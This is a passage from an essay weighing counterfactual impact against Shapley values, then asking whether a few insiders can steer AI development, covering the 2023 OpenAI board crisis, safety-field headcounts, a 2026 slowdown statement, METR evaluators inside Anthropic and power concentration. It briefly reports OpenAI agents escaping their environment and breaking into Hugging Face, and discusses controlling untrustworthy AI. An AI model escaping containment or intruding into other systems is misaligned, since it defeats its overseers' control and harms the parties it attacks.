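Fuller's ship has the same problem as the three contributors. The tab turned the ship in the sense that the ship would not have turned without it, but the same is true of the rudder and the helmsman. If the turn is worth 90, each has a Shapley value of 30.

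If the ship also had a steering engine that could have swung the rudder without the tab, the tab's counterfactual impact would fall from 90 to 0. Its Shapley value would fall to 7.5, the same as the engine's, while the rudder's and the helmsman's would rise to 37.5 each. These values would change only because something else could have done the tab's job, since the tab would be as small and as easy to move as before.

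### Credit and choice

Sempere argues that people should try to maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. With Shapley values, the shares of the credit always sum to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and nobody can gain credit by waiting until everyone else has committed. He also thinks the Shapley value leads to better decisions. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. If they both give to a project that costs $2,000, they produce 15 units of good. If each pays for a separate $1,000 project, they produce 10 units each, or 20 altogether.

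Alice and Bob can each claim a counterfactual impact of 15 for the joint project, because it would have failed if either had not taken part. Each can claim only 10 for working separately. If both maximize their counterfactual impact, they choose the joint project and the world loses 5 units of value. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximizing Shapley value leads them to the better plan.

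But suppose that Bob has already paid his $1,000 to the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can now add 15 units by completing the project or 10 by paying for something else, so she should complete it. If she counts only her half of the 15 units, she will compare 7.5 with 10 and make the wrong choice. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit raised the same kind of objection to judging an act by one's share of a joint result.

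Defenders of the Shapley value reply that Alice should treat Bob's payment as fixed. She is then the only contributor left, and her Shapley value is 15. This is right, but with a single contributor the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact, so Alice would have got the same answer by asking what difference her money makes.

If Bob hasn't decided yet, the two donors can talk and treat their $2,000 as a single gift, which makes a difference of 20 units if they split up and 15 if they don't. They can then choose the better plan without dividing any credit. The mistake in Sempere's example was to compare two impacts calculated under different assumptions about the other donor's choice.

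Funders often watch one another and adjust their giving. If a foundation always pays the last missing part of a budget, other donors may learn to hold back. The foundation has to account for these later reactions when it estimates what would happen without its grant, which is difficult. Using the Shapley value doesn't remove the difficulty, because it requires estimating what every possible group of contributors would have achieved.

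The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a single contributor. In another of Sempere's invented examples, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people and a small charity sends out reminders that bring in 500,000 more. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. The charity's counterfactual impact is 500,000 either way, which is the figure a donor needs when deciding whether to pay for the reminders. The Shapley value is more useful afterwards, for dividing a prize or reminding the charity that it relied on the government to vaccinate people.

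Fuller's metaphor leaves out most of this. He describes one ship and one tab, whereas a donor or a person choosing a career has to decide which of many ships to try to turn. He also leaves out probability, because his tab works every time. By the usual reckoning in effective altruism, a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 10,000 people is worth 100 lives on average, so it is better than saving 50 people for certain but worse than saving 200. And Fuller doesn't mention anyone else who might have turned the same tab, or who might be about to turn it back.

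## Can a few people shift the outcome of AI development?

Someone looking for leverage would want a ship that matters a great deal, is already moving fast and has few people trying to steer it. Some people think the development of AI is that ship. Their argument has four premises, though its defenders rarely list them together:

1. A small number of companies and officials make the decisive choices.
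2. Few people work on making AI safe, relative to what is at stake.
3. The choices these companies and officials make now will be hard to reverse.
4. The people who act can tell which direction is better.

Two of these repeat conditions for a trim tab, which has to be in the right place and turn the right way.

Buck Shlegeris, who researches ways to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, defends a modest version of the argument in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a careless AI company where only ten employees take seriously the risk of losing control of its systems, and he thinks those ten could substantially reduce the risk from that company if they were really thoughtful. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, goes further and suggests that the technical staff of AI companies may be the most powerful workforce in modern history.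 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

None of the three mentions Fuller's trim tab, and no one prominent in this debate is known to have used it. The Brookings article says researchers have their hands "on the wheel", which makes steering sound easier than it has been.

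### Who makes the decisive choices

Few organisations build the most advanced AI. When President Trump sought an industry agreement on safety in September 2026, six companies signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Officials also have power. Export controls took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use for several weeks in 2026. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials thought it had similar capabilities (Fortune, 2026).

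It is less clear that employees can change what these companies do. The Brookings article argues that they can because few people have their skills. An AI technologist told its author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but losing such people could still ruin a company. The article concedes, though, that a single employee probably can't stop a release, because the leaders control the budget.

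Shlegeris assumes that the ten employees in his scenario would have little political capital. They would have to choose safety measures that took so few resources and caused so little disruption that the company would find it easier to tolerate the employees than to fire them. He imagines them having 3 per cent of the company's computing power. One reader, drawing on experience at Google, guessed 0.3 per cent and replied that almost every useful measure disrupts someone else's work. The same reader thought that ten well-chosen people might achieve something, but that ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't.

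### The OpenAI board in 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

If the directors had done nothing, Altman would have kept running OpenAI. Their decision removed him for less than a week, and most of them lost their seats over it. They also used up influence that others had paid for. Open Philanthropy, a large funder in effective altruism, had obtained a board seat when it granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

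Altman would probably not have returned if the staff had stayed quiet. The board had already named a replacement, and Microsoft's offer was a threat only if employees would accept it. But investors were also pressing for his return, so he might have come back anyway.

The episode is poor evidence that ten worried employees could overrule their boss. The Brookings article counts it as evidence of employees' power, but it took more than 90 per cent of the company, and they used their power to bring the boss back. Many of them also had money at stake in a planned sale of employee shares.

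### How many people work on safety

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research. At around the same time, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 6,600 positions between them. These figures suggest roughly one safety worker for every six positions at the three companies, though some safety researchers are counted in both. The safety field has probably grown since then.

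Some parts of the field are much smaller. Hadshar (2025) examines the risk that AI could let a small group take control of a society in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours. She knew of only a few dozen people working on this risk, and even fewer full-time.

These counts support the claim that AI safety is neglected, but they don't show how much one more person would achieve. Hadshar writes that so few people have tried to prevent extreme concentration of power that nobody yet knows what works. The counts also leave out people working against AI safety efforts. Leading the Future, a network of political fundraising groups backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

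### What people can undo

Many decisions about AI are easy to reverse. Anthropic's suspended models came back after a few weeks, and Altman returned to OpenAI days after its board fired him. A company that delays a release can still release the model later, but once it has let anyone download the model, it can't get the copies back.

Hadshar is concerned with a less familiar kind of permanence. A company whose AI can do AI research might use it to build better AI, which would speed up the research further. The company could pull so far ahead that its rivals never caught up. It could then use its wealth to buy political influence, and use that influence to protect its wealth. Hadshar grants that this accelerating progress may never happen, or may end soon enough for others to catch up.

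Amodei thinks the process has already started. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. He fears that, left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. He can observe the speed-up from inside a company, but the loss of control is a forecast. The third premise is therefore strongest for decisions about how far to let AI build AI, and much weaker for most decisions about products.

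### Which way to push

Insiders disagree about which direction to steer AI development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training the most powerful models entirely. Amodei wants to slow down but thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Depending on who was right, either some concerned people spent 2023 pushing for something of little use or Amodei was part of the problem.

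The leading AI companies are the most awkward evidence for the fourth premise. According to Transformer, people founded OpenAI partly because of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic and then Safe Superintelligence. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something was going wrong.

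The usual reply is the replaceability argument, that others would have built the same systems anyway. Its weakness, as with Fuller's dome, is that they might have done so later. Amodei now says that even an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the risk. If the worried founders brought powerful AI forward by a year or two, then by his own reasoning they lost time that could have mattered a great deal. He could answer that extra time was less useful when the models were too weak to study, and that a careful company at the front can improve how the rest behave. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Nobody can say by how much, since that would require knowing what Google and others would have done without competition from OpenAI and Anthropic.

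Well-meaning people can also do harm simply because there are many of them. Suppose that ten people could each found a new AI company or publish a dangerous model, and that doing so would in fact be harmful. Each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it as good. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that someone goes ahead is

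1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

Suppose ten people can each take a harmful action alone, and each has a nine in ten chance of correctly deciding against it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 65 per cent. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues at Oxford called this problem the unilateralist's curse. If at least six of the ten had to agree, the chance would fall to about 1 in 6,800. In practice the ten would read the same arguments and tend to make the same mistakes, so the true chance would be lower than 65 per cent in the first case and much higher than 1 in 6,800 in the second.

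A rule that people should act only when most of their peers agree also stops the one person who is right when everybody else is wrong. Fuller thought of himself as such a person. The rule makes more sense for acts that are hard to undo. In AI, it is more useful for restraining efforts to speed up the race, which one company can do by itself, than efforts to slow it down, which usually take several companies.

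### "Pacing the Frontier" and what followed

The statement *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, was an attempt to get that agreement. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed it within days, and the programmer Simon Willison reported a count of 1,324 by early August. That is more than McAleese's estimate for the whole safety field, although signing a statement is much less work than a full-time job. Senior figures also signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

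They asked only that the US government back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world control the pace of automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

Over the summer, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman agreed within hours. The White House accord of 29 September is a one-page voluntary agreement that calls for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

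Anthropic's attempts to influence Congress went less smoothly. It offered an AI safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, although it had broadly opposed such overrides, and one of its policy officials later backed away from parts of the bill. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that this added to distrust in Washington, where lawmakers were already tired of hearing AI executives promise prosperity and warn of doom.

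On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies, and would let the government block training or releases. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would use the law to shut out competitors. He argued that the rules impose fixed costs that big companies can absorb but makers of many small custom models cannot. Safety advocates have long replied that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and alter them. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

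VandeHei and Allen write that eleven weeks after the September essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. On a smaller scale, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

Without the statement, the slowdown debate would most likely have come later or with less unity, but there is no good way to measure the difference. Amodei gives two reasons for his September call, the faster progress and the break-in at Hugging Face, and both would have been there anyway. He did take the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the statement. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines said he had signed it because it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. The statement may have made it easier for the chief executives to speak up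 at the same time.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. The six-person team has company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings.

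Six people are a small tab on a very large company, and they can't turn the rudder themselves. They can find things out and tell the public, who may then put pressure on Anthropic, so their influence depends on how much they can publish. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is reasonable for a company worried about a race, but the redactions leave readers having to trust METR's judgement.

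Without the new access, METR would probably have kept reviewing Anthropic's risk reports from outside, as it had for the past year. If METR had refused, Anthropic could have asked someone else, since it was already working with two other evaluators, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The access probably helped by letting some outsiders know more, and sooner. Anthropic is not yet known to have changed a decision because of what the six found, though such a case might well be confidential.

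### When rivals keep going

If employees slow down one company, another may overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. Every company would prefer that they all slowed down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do.

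If the leading company is g weeks ahead of its nearest rival and delays by d weeks, the next advance arrives later by d or g weeks, whichever is smaller. A six-week delay like Anthropic's gives the world six more weeks if the rival is two months behind, but only two if the rival is two weeks behind. If the company isn't leading, its delay gains no time. This assumes that the rival doesn't react to the delay.

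Amodei thinks rivals do take notice, at least of good practices. When new recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of a strategy that also benefits his company, but it is plausible where staff are scarce. The strategy works better for spreading safety measures that require little sacrifice than for persuading a company to give up its lead.

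Competition is also less damaging to Shlegeris's claim than to plans for a slowdown, because the ten employees he describes aren't trying to slow the race. If they catch a dangerous system before it escapes from their company, rivals working faster won't undo that.

### Insiders and voters

For years, people worried about AI mostly tried to persuade researchers, executives and policymakers in private. Some feared that public attention would set off a race. Transformer argues that this focus on private persuasion left lobbyists and populists to shape public opinion, and that the field now needs a broad coalition. That coalition is still far from being built. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

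The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement. He thinks the field's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. He also fears that a coalition formed around jobs, children and data centres would drop human extinction from its agenda. Transformer replies that extinction already comes last among the public's worries about AI, so people concerned about it may need allies to get any attention from lawmakers.

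On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). These measures aimed to restrict construction, whereas the Californian freeze vote of 1982 only sent a request to Washington.

The votes show that large numbers of ordinary people can put limits on the industry while its leaders are still asking for them, although a company that can't build in one town may build in another. They do not show that the public would support Amodei's law, because opponents of data centres mostly talk about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Private persuasion and public pressure can also work together, because an employee who argues for caution has a stronger case when voters are angry.

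### Power in a few hands

If a few people can steer AI towards safety, they or others could also steer it towards their own advantage. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting him or the industry set the pace. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But Amodei wants limits on the pace written into law, which would move some of the power to officials. They could misuse the authority to block a company's training, just as executives could misuse the lack of any limit.

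Huge projects now need many people to cooperate. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Workers who think a project is wrong can refuse to help. If AI systems did the work, a small group would no longer have to convince workers to take part.

This also threatens the power that the Brookings article attributes to AI researchers and predicts will keep growing along with the technology. OpenAI's employees were able to bring Altman back because the company could not run without them, but that will stop being true if AI takes over most of their work. If Hadshar is right, employees have a limited time to use their leverage.

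She suggests technical safeguards, such as audits to check whether someone has secretly trained an AI system to serve their own interests. But people in authority might remove the safeguards once they became inconvenient. For now, she thinks most people should keep the danger in mind rather than work on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire.
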